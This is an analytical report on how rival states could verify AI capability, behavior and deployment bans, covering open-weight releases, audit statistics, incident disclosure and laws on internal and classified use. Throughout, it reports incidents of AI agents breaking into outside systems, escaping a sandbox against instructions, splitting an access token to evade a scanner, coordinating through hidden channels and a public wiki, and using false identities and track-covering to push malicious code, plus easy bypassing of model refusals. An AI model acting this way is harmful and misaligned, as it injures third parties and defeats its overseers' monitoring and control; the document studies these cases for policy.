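CAISI's trend for DeepSeek V4 Pro compares publicly released models in both countries, so a four-month lag in China's best open-weight model doesn't establish that China as a whole is four months behind. A published model sets a lower limit on what its country's developers can do, but no upper limit, because developers choose which weights to publish and a state program may publish none.

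Companies have already delayed publishing weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on July 16 but planned to publish the weights by July 27. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but withheld the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, anyone judging Z.ai by its published weights would have underestimated its capabilities.

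A developer can also publish a weaker model than it could have made. Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material from the training data for Kimi-K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on November 5. Colville reports that, by Moonshot's own account, this lowered the model's cyber performance by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, up from its predecessor's 33. Moonshot attributed the gain to better general coding data, which it said had also improved hacking skill. Developers may therefore find it difficult to hold back a dangerous skill without weakening the model's ordinary programming, which makes published models somewhat better evidence of a developer's abilities than the selection problem alone would suggest.

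The selection could become stricter. A DeepSeek researcher told a conference panel in November that the company was exploring limits on some model capabilities. Analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) thought Beijing might soon change its rules. A rival therefore cannot use open releases to rule out a much stronger secret Chinese model, though none of this is evidence that one exists. A capability ban would give a state another reason to keep its strongest model private.

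### The same weights, trained again

A test result can also go out of date even if the weights the testers downloaded don't change. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training is the training a developer does after a model has learned from its main body of data. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October and found that its ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

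Even if CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 was accurate about the weights it tested, it gave little indication of what a skilled team could make from them by August. Z.ai trained the model further and published the result. A military or intelligence service, in China or any other state, could download the published weights, attempt similar training and keep the new version secret, though it might lack Z.ai's skill, data or computing power.

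Safeguards are an even weaker guide to what a published model might do for a hostile user. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but repeating the task a few times got around the refusal. CAISI did not remove any model's trained refusals before testing, so it calls its findings on misuse a lower bound.

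Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own safeguards are better, but the government institutes' findings on earlier models are similar. A capability ban therefore needs to consider what a model can do without its refusals.

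### One ban, two burdens

Suppose two rival states, North and South, agree to ban AI models with a certain capability, and each builds a model that has it. North's companies publish their models' weights, while South keeps its model in a government laboratory. If testing detects the banned capability in 80% of the published models that have it, and intelligence gathering detects it in 10% of the hidden ones (both figures are invented), North is eight times as likely as South to be caught for the same violation.

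If North stops publishing its model weights, it keeps the model and its risk of getting caught falls from 80% to 10%. The two states then face the same risk, but each side's verifier has lost its best evidence. A ban that relies on open weights for verification therefore discourages states from publishing them.

An American negotiator might reply that published models get more scrutiny because they pose more risk. Criminals and hostile states can use a published hacking model without anyone watching, while a company can cut off a customer who misuses a closed one. This argument is good if the ban is meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, but much weaker if the two governments mainly fear each other. A closed model in an intelligence service may be more likely to be used to attack a grid than a public one that the grid's defenders can also download and study.

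Under behavior and use bans, the burden partly shifts to countries whose companies publish weights. A closed operator could produce logs showing what its model did and who instructed it, though these would help only if its rival believed them. A country whose companies had released weights could not account for every copy, or even know how many there are. If an agent running on Chinese weights got into a power company's computers, the weights alone would be poor evidence that China was responsible.

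A narrower ban, on publishing dangerous weights, would be unusually easy to check because any state could see the release and test the file. But by then nobody could undo the release, and the ban would mainly restrict the country that publishes weights. In November, China's premier, Li Qiang, praised open-source AI as a way for countries to share the technology's benefits. He would be unlikely to welcome a treaty that ended the practice but left American closed models unrestricted.

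### Ways to even out the inspection

Each state could let the other's institute test its closed models. Allies already do something similar. According to NIST, the British and American institutes have run a joint pre-deployment test. For their work on Kimi K3, the two institutes also had access to versions of American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers don't get. Equal treatment would mean giving a Chinese institute the same versions.

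Washington would probably object that this gives a rival an unrestricted hacking tool and answers that could help train Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee already claims that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. Beijing could object that American testers would use any access to build a case for sanctions. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (Huxiu, 2026) contains a Chinese translation of a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which urged the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The Chinese editors wrote in their introduction that such claims of threat ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. Testing inside a jointly guarded data center, as Harack and colleagues propose, might reduce American worries about copying, but it would do little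 to ease Chinese worries about how Washington used the results.

A required test before release would come while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that some testing at this stage is already possible, since the two institutes published it four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. But the model's hosting setup limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. For fuller testing, testers would need either the weights themselves or more time before release.

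China could fairly object that this rule gives a foreign institute influence over Chinese companies' products while exempting any American model that nobody plans to release. The rule would treat the two countries more equally if it applied to every model once training finished, whether or not the developer planned to release it. The United States would then have to open its private models to Chinese testers, and both countries' armed forces would have to disclose that they had models to test.

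**Declarations of unreleased models.** States could instead list every model trained with more than an agreed amount of computing, including unreleased ones, and give its test scores and a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. This would address the selection problem most directly. American companies would worry about revealing their plans to competitors, and both governments would worry about revealing how far their military programs had advanced. Chinese developers are already reluctant to disclose much beyond the weights. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, many withhold details of their internal safety tests, and under Chinese rules, reports of serious incidents go to the authorities but need not be made public.

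Open releases would let rivals partly check a country's declared list of models. If a company published a model that its country should have included in its last declaration but didn't, a rival could show the omission without an inspection. This check wouldn't work on a state that never published models, so rivals would have to check its list by monitoring its computing power and using intelligence.

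## Behavior prohibitions: monitoring systems and detecting incidents

A verifier checking a behavior ban can look for the traces an AI agent leaves when it breaks into computers. During 2026, AI developers and a British government institute disclosed a series of unauthorized acts by their agents. No treaty covered these acts, but they are good evidence of who notices such incidents and how long it takes.

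### Tendency and act

An act of misbehavior is one occasion on which a model did something forbidden, and its tendency to misbehave is the share of runs in which it would do so.

The tendency depends on the setting as well as the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built a test of how readily a model compromises the computers around it during a hacking evaluation. On that test, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. A treaty that banned a tendency would therefore have to specify the setting, and the state proving its compliance would ask for the mildest one. The treaty would also have to permit some rate above zero, because no number of tests can show that a model will never misbehave. Checking the rate, like checking a capability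 clause, would require access to the rival's model.

It is simpler to ban the act itself, as the behavior clause in the grid example does, but no state can promise that its agents will never breach the ban. If agents misbehave in one run in 10,000, a country whose companies run a million tasks will have about 100 unintended breaches.

A workable treaty could forbid the act and also give states duties that people can carry out, such as monitoring agents, stopping them after an alarm and reporting what happened. On June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking evaluation whose agents were passing messages through a shared server, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A duty to stop suspicious runs would have covered the scan, but a ban on entering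 other people's computers would not have, because the network belonged to OpenAI.

### What a clean audit leaves open

Suppose a forbidden act occurs in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that an auditor sees none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

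After 300 clean runs, an auditor can rule out violation rates above about 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 violations in a million runs. To rule out rates above one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean runs.

A small audit can also miss a common problem. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models attacked simulated networks in 122 runs. The testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It created several false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

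If every run had the same 10-in-122 chance of such an act, a 20-run audit would miss the problem about 18% of the time. But the models differed greatly:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Rate | Chance that 20 runs show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 18% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 56% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

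The other five models averaged about nine runs each. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few runs, but by the exact equation, a model with nine clean runs could still have a rate of up to 28%. Any one of the five could therefore have behaved as badly as Mythos 5.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. UK AISI notes that the public can't get the models in this configuration, and that a mistake in some of the task instructions led agents to believe there was no permitted solution. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. When agents learn from each other, violations come in clusters, and an audit that finds no violations before the first discovery is weak evidence about what happens after it.

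Rare behavior needs continuous monitoring because audits are too small to find it. If a system commits a violation in one of every 10,000 runs, a 300-run audit has a 3% chance of seeing one. An operator's million ordinary runs would contain about 100 violations, but only a monitor that covered all the runs could find most of them. Discussing manipulative systems, participants in The Future Society's December 2025 meeting also called for a legal duty to monitor widely used systems after release, since behavior can change once people are using them.

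Monitoring creates work because people have to sort correct alarms from false ones. If a monitor caught 90% of those 100 violations and wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, it would raise about 90 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. OpenAI's decision on June 27 shows that people can misjudge an alarm even after tracing it to its source. UK AISI had no monitor watching the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned activity there began on July 25, but staff noticed only on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the test system.

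### Evidence a rival can see

The operator holds the most detailed evidence. A rival has to rely on whatever reaches other people's computers, or on someone willing to talk.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Can a rival get it without the operator's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs | Which model ran, its instructions and every action it took | No |
| Automated monitors | That an agent is misbehaving now | No, if they run on the operator's systems |
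| Network records | Which computers exchanged data, and when | Partly, from the victim's network or by interception |
| Victims' reports | The intrusion, the methods and the damage | Yes, if the victim noticed and shares what it knows |
| Public traces | Posts, edits and proposed code that agents left on open websites | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | What the operator knew, and whether it hid anything | Sometimes, but a rival can't count on it |

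Whether outsiders can see a forbidden behavior depends on where it happens. One red line that The Future Society's participants discussed would ban AI systems from coordinating through hidden channels. OpenAI's agents did something close to this by encoding messages in folder names on an internal server, where no outsider could have seen them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose researcher helped investigate, counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

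Other agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, left messages that anyone could read on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13 while looking for answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face noticed first, through its automated monitoring, and reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't know which model was behind it or whether that model was commercial or open-weight.

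Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, but the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. A government would be wise to have such a model ready in case it has to investigate an attack on its own networks.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 an alarm led OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI concluded from these matches that its agents were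 probably responsible, and it announced this on July 21.

A foreign state that read the July 16 disclosure would have learned that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, which is most of what it would need to establish that somebody had breached a behavior ban. The disclosure did not reveal who ran the agent. The state might have suspected OpenAI if it had intercepted traffic or obtained the server name from Hugging Face's investigation, but confirming the link took records from both companies.

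In other cases the victim seems to have noticed nothing. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) describes an intrusion into a government website that publishes health statistics. The agent reached non-public files, but investigators found no patient records among them. The intrusion reportedly happened on June 18, and the Australian government reportedly heard about it 12 weeks later, on September 10.

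Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Google reportedly disclosed breaches by its own models in September. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) reports that several Indian companies never detected agents reading their files, and that the cases became known because the model providers voluntarily disclosed them.

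Even operators don't have a complete list of incidents involving their own AI agents. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* adds that the company was still searching about 50 petabytes of its own data and expected the search to take months.

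| Incident | Who noticed or disclosed it | What a foreign state could have established alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | The victim, then OpenAI | An AI agent attacked, operator unknown |
| UK AISI's tests, July 25–28 | UK AISI, which ran the agents | Somebody with false identities proposed malicious code |
| Medicare portal, reportedly June 18 | Reports appeared in September | Probably nothing, unless it was monitoring the portal |
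| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | Anthropic | Only what the victims noticed |
| German wiki, about two months | Site moderators, then independent researchers | Most of the activity, and a probable link to OpenAI |

The German wiki incident is the best case for a foreign verifier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that independent researchers called the Nightingale collective traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which is weak evidence of its involvement because anybody can choose such a name. But the activity also stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site, which is harder to explain if OpenAI wasn't involved.

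OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

Volunteers soon found more. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that reused access keys they had found online to query an FBI crime-statistics database. Some of these queries, and one user's key, appeared in a public log of visits to Vanderbilt University's website. An intelligence service could run the same kind of search with far more staff and without asking OpenAI. It would still miss any act that left traces only in private logs.

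### Malfunction or order

A state that identifies the operator still has to work out whether anyone ordered the act. UK AISI's incident is an especially awkward example because the operator was part of a government. The agent behaved much as a spy planting malicious code would. It used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. When someone publicly challenged its proposed code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

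A rival that had traced that activity to the institute before Britain disclosed it would have had good evidence that a British government computer had attacked public software. But it could not have seen the task instructions, which never told the agent to deceive anyone.

Most of the evidence that an act was accidental is in records like these. Investigators worked out the Hugging Face agents' purpose from what the agents did and wrote. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical postmortem concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

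A rival state would have less reason to be so generous. A government could disguise an attack by giving an agent an impossible test and letting it discover that the answer might be on the target's servers. The logs would show an agent trying too hard to pass a test. If an order and a malfunction would leave the same traces, a verifier who initially thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody ordered the intrusion should still think 30% after examining them.

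Some evidence could change that estimate. Agents that search for test answers are less suspicious than agents that map a grid's control network. An operator that promptly stops its agents and warns the victim also looks more innocent, although a guilty state might do both once it expected exposure. MyJoyOnline reports that the CSA, a cybersecurity body, wants a way for defenders to identify an agent's ultimate owner. An ownership label would help clear an honest operator after an accident, but a state planning an attack would omit or forge it.

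The behavior clause covers unauthorized entry whether or not anyone ordered it, but governments would still want to know whether it was intentional before choosing between demanding repairs and retaliating. They might need a formal investigation to find out.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Operators can often learn why an agent acted by reading its chain of thought. One agent in the Hugging Face incident wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI responded to the incident by devoting significantly more computing power to automated monitoring of chains of thought.

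Monitoring a model's chain of thought may be becoming a less reliable way to detect misbehavior. Nolan reports that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much its chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehavior. This admission is more credible than most company statements about safety because it counts against a product OpenAI was releasing. However, it is one company's assessment of one model, and it does not show that models across the industry are changing at the same rate.

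If agents' reasoning keeps getting less readable, operators will find it harder to judge an agent's intent and stop it before it acts. Establishing what it did will be less difficult than either. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of actions without reading any of the agents' reasoning, so the loss of readable reasoning could weaken a ban on acts less than a ban on intentions.

This evidence was always of little use to a rival, because the operator holds it, decides what to release and could alter it. Even investigators on good terms with OpenAI worked within its limits. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days on the company's premises and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope, which Nolan describes as roughly the week of the breach. David Krueger,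 a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate for future access.

### What mandatory reporting would add

Laws that require operators to report incidents would give governments some of the operators' private evidence. According to Nolan, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about the German wiki, but would not say when it arrived.

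The United States has no equivalent. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed there so far would not cover these events. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One later wrote that the company had refused to answer. OpenAI says it is developing a voluntary framework for disclosure.

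Older laws can also reveal incidents. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case reported to Spain's data protection agency, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and accessed personal data. Such reports start with harm to the victim, so they don't depend on the AI developer's willingness to disclose incidents.

An operator can report only what it has noticed and understood. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the improvised message board, but the leaders responsible for security incidents still didn't understand its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. Governments also can't fill the gap with press reports alone. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack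 German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the wiki episode to spring 2024, two years too early.

The number of incidents a state reports can mislead its rivals. Suppose AI agents from two rival states, North and South, each commit 100 violations in a year. North's operators detect 80 and report them all, while South's detect 10 and report five. North then appears to have 16 times as many violations as South. A treaty that punished states by the number of incidents they reported would reward South for monitoring less, so negotiators would do better to penalize concealment more heavily than accidents.

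Victims abroad could help expose concealment. If they notice one intrusion in ten and South's agents break into 50 foreign systems, the chance that all 50 intrusions go unnoticed is only about 0.5%. The victims would then have to connect the intrusions to South. When Hugging Face first disclosed an intrusion, it could not connect it to OpenAI.

States could copy the way the two companies solved that problem. The victim's government would send its rival a few technical traces, such as stolen credentials or the address of a storage account, and the rival would have to search its operators' logs for them. The requests could go through the AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. But each request would reveal what the victim can detect, and a full answer might reveal an unreleased model, as OpenAI's report on Hugging Face did. Governments would be especially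 reluctant to search the logs of secret military systems.

A victim could test an admission by holding back some details of the attack and seeing whether the operator knew them. But if the rival replied that it had found nothing, the victim could not tell whether the rival had failed to search its logs, missed the relevant ones or lied.

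## Systems used only inside laboratories and governments

Victims, website moderators and volunteer researchers uncovered part of what OpenAI's agents did in 2026 because the agents had touched computers that belonged to other people. A system used only inside one organization may never touch anyone else's computers. It has no outside users and few outside victims, and its operator owns all the logs. If a model copied itself to a second server in the same building without permission, it would breach a ban on self-copying, but staff could delete the copy without anyone outside knowing.

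If victims notice only one intrusion in ten, they will almost certainly catch at least one of 50. But if 50 forbidden acts happen inside a laboratory and only one in a hundred touches an outside computer, the chance that any outsider notices falls to about 5% at the same detection rate.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organization that built it, while classified deployment is use by a military or intelligence agency under official secrecy. Rival states can see little of either, but companies must follow laws that often exempt a government's own armed forces and intelligence agencies.

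### What developers do with unreleased models

Companies often use models internally before selling them, and never sell some of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes systems that write code, analyze experiments and help build their successors. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

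A model used only internally often has fewer restrictions than the version customers get. Developers may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. They may also let the model read and change private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions could cause harm with such a system, deliberately or through careless instructions.

Internal systems can also change without outsiders being able to tell when. For example, a company might assess a model in January, train it on the company's own code every day in February, and split it into several versions for different teams. By March, the assessment may not accurately describe any version. A treaty that required a test before each public release would never apply to these models.

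When a company sells a model, its rivals can learn about it from users, researchers and journalists, even if the company discloses nothing. Kwon and Casper point out that purely internal use produces no such signals. An intelligence service could still recruit an employee or break into the company's network, but it would have to know which company to target.

### A pause that outsiders learned about afterward

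OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a model misbehaving during limited internal use. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the misbehavior.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier meant to keep it off outside networks, and then submitted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

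OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Any government could read the submission on its public page, but it looked like a good contest entry, and the instruction it violated was in OpenAI's private records.

In another case, which left no such public trace, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner detected an access token, a kind of digital key, and blocked it. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never saw the whole token. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Without the operator's records, a verifier would have had no way to learn about the incident.

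OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like these. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and that reviews whole sequences of actions, since each step can look acceptable alone. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out.

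OpenAI then restored limited access and published the account several weeks later. A foreign government would have learned of the violations, the pause and the restart only then. The account doesn't give the dates or number of the incidents, so an outsider couldn't calculate how often the model misbehaved or whether the rate had fallen.

OpenAI also said in the account that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. On the day it published this, its staff found the Hugging Face credentials that linked its agents to that attack. The two facts don't necessarily conflict, because the assurance covered one model's internal use and the agents in the attack were taking part in a hacking evaluation. But an outside reader could not have known how much the assurance left out.

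By August OpenAI was warning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Boston 25 News reported in *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) that many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in September that the company had not disclosed incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

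### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover at least some internal use. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union has its AI Act and a code of practice, which details the act's requirements for developers of general-purpose models who sign the code.

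| Rules | What a large developer owes on internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who receives the confidential reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A high-level account of its safety processes; incident reports throughout a model's life | 15 days, or two for the most severe | EU authorities |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework that covers internal use; regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services |
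| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, plus registration every two years | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's rules cover internal use. The AI Act regulates a general-purpose model when its developer places it on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers most internal use, because under a recital to the act, a model counts as marketed once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. Even on the broader reading, the code requires detailed reports on a model's abilities only when a developer places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly get a general description of company policy, and an incident report if something goes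 wrong.

The American laws mention internal use explicitly but leave much to the developer. Both require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively". The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. It sends the state summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

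The split access token case shows how open to interpretation these definitions are. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the kinds of critical safety incident under New York's law. One is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which California's committee analysis describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's model certainly got around a control, but it openly explained what it was doing, and the company could argue that stealing answers to a problem did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. If a similar case arose after the law took effect, the company would be the first to judge whether it met the definition, and the state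 might never hear of it.

Very little of this information is meant for foreign governments. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York may pass them to other governmental entities, such as the attorney general. Neither law, as Kwon and Casper describe it, names a foreign government as a recipient. A rival can read the safety frameworks that companies must publish and will be able to read California's annual report on critical safety incidents, due from January 2027. The California Legislature's analysis describes the information in that report as anonymized and aggregated, so the report might show that incidents were becoming more common, but it would not establish that a particular laboratory had broken a treaty.

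The EU is a partial exception because it regulates American companies, and OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to it. But European officials can demand such reports largely because the companies want to do business in Europe. They would have no similar leverage over a Chinese or American government laboratory that sold nothing there.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is closer to what a verifier would need. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials would have to know a secret system existed before they could ask for it, and that the bill's ban on noncompliant deployment would apply only once the system left the developer's custody.

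### Classified deployment

Lawmakers usually exclude military and intelligence uses from AI rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding treaty on AI and human rights, does not cover national defense, and its members do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still respect international law, which a rival state could cite but could not use to inspect anything. Even New York's law for commercial developers lets them remove national security material from their public reports.

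A government that buys its AI from a company may still face limits in the contract. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of War for classified work on terms that barred using them for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

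American law and the department's own policies also restrict surveillance and weapons. But the department can rewrite its policies, and outsiders can't easily challenge secret conduct in court. The contract may have been the only limit on these uses that anyone outside the government could insist on, and the government could escape it by changing suppliers. A military that builds its own model or downloads an open-weight one doesn't have to negotiate with a supplier.

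A Chinese official could learn what two of the terms were about from the parties' public dispute, but could not read the full contract, see what other suppliers had agreed to, or check whether the department had complied while the terms were in force. Even Anthropic might have struggled to check compliance, since a supplier may see little of what happens on a customer's classified network. The terms were also not written for China's benefit. The surveillance limit protected people in the United States, and neither restriction would have prevented an AI attack on a foreign electricity grid if a human officer had ordered it.

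### Managed access

Harack and colleagues expect that verifying how states use AI will be harder than verifying how they train it. Use happens in many places and involves more private information. A small amount of use might be enough to create a cyber weapon, so the verifier might have to examine a large share of all use. Most existing methods of proving what a model did are also many times slower than running the model.

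Managed access, a practice from arms control, partly solves the secrecy problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can limit what foreign inspectors see at a suspected site. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of opening all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it withheld was unrelated to a violation.

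Random inspections are best at catching large violations. Suppose a laboratory has 40 server rooms and inspectors may choose ten at random. If a forbidden system runs in one room, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If it runs in eight, they have about a 92% chance of choosing at least one of them.

Even in the right room, physical managed access would reveal little about an AI system's behavior. Inspectors at a chemical plant can sample a tank even if their hosts have logged off every computer in the building, but in an AI laboratory the evidence is on the computers. A rack of servers looks the same whether or not an agent on it has disobeyed its instructions. Managed access could still help rivals count chips and confirm that monitoring equipment was intact.

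Harack and colleagues describe a digital equivalent that uses the same cryptographic commitments and neutral data center as their scheme for testing models. The operator's equipment would commit to every exchange with a model, and the verifier would then choose exchanges at random for the center to check. But if one exchange in 10,000 contained a violation, the center would have to check about 30,000 exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding a violation.

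The states could also agree to delay checks. A laboratory or a military might let its records be examined a year later, when they had become less sensitive, and the delay could shrink as trust grew. Managed access of this kind could work between rivals once the equipment existed, but each side would learn about violations late and might never learn about rare ones.

### Separate sites and sealed containers

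An inspector who walks past AI hardware learns little, but one who walks past a new weapon or an advanced factory may learn a great deal. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend keeping AI data centers away from such sites where possible. Separation doesn't prove compliance, but it removes one good reason to refuse an inspection. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, by contrast, the office that had hidden weapons programs also guarded the president. Rivals could separate their sites without trusting each other, and for new buildings this might cost little. Separation is much less suitable for computers that a military wants close to its forces or inside an existing secret base.

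States could also exempt a limited number of sensitive sites at first and reduce the number over time. The exemptions would reveal some information, such as roughly how much computing power a state reserved for its military. The exempt sites would also be the obvious places to put a forbidden system, so a rival would probably accept them only if they were small.

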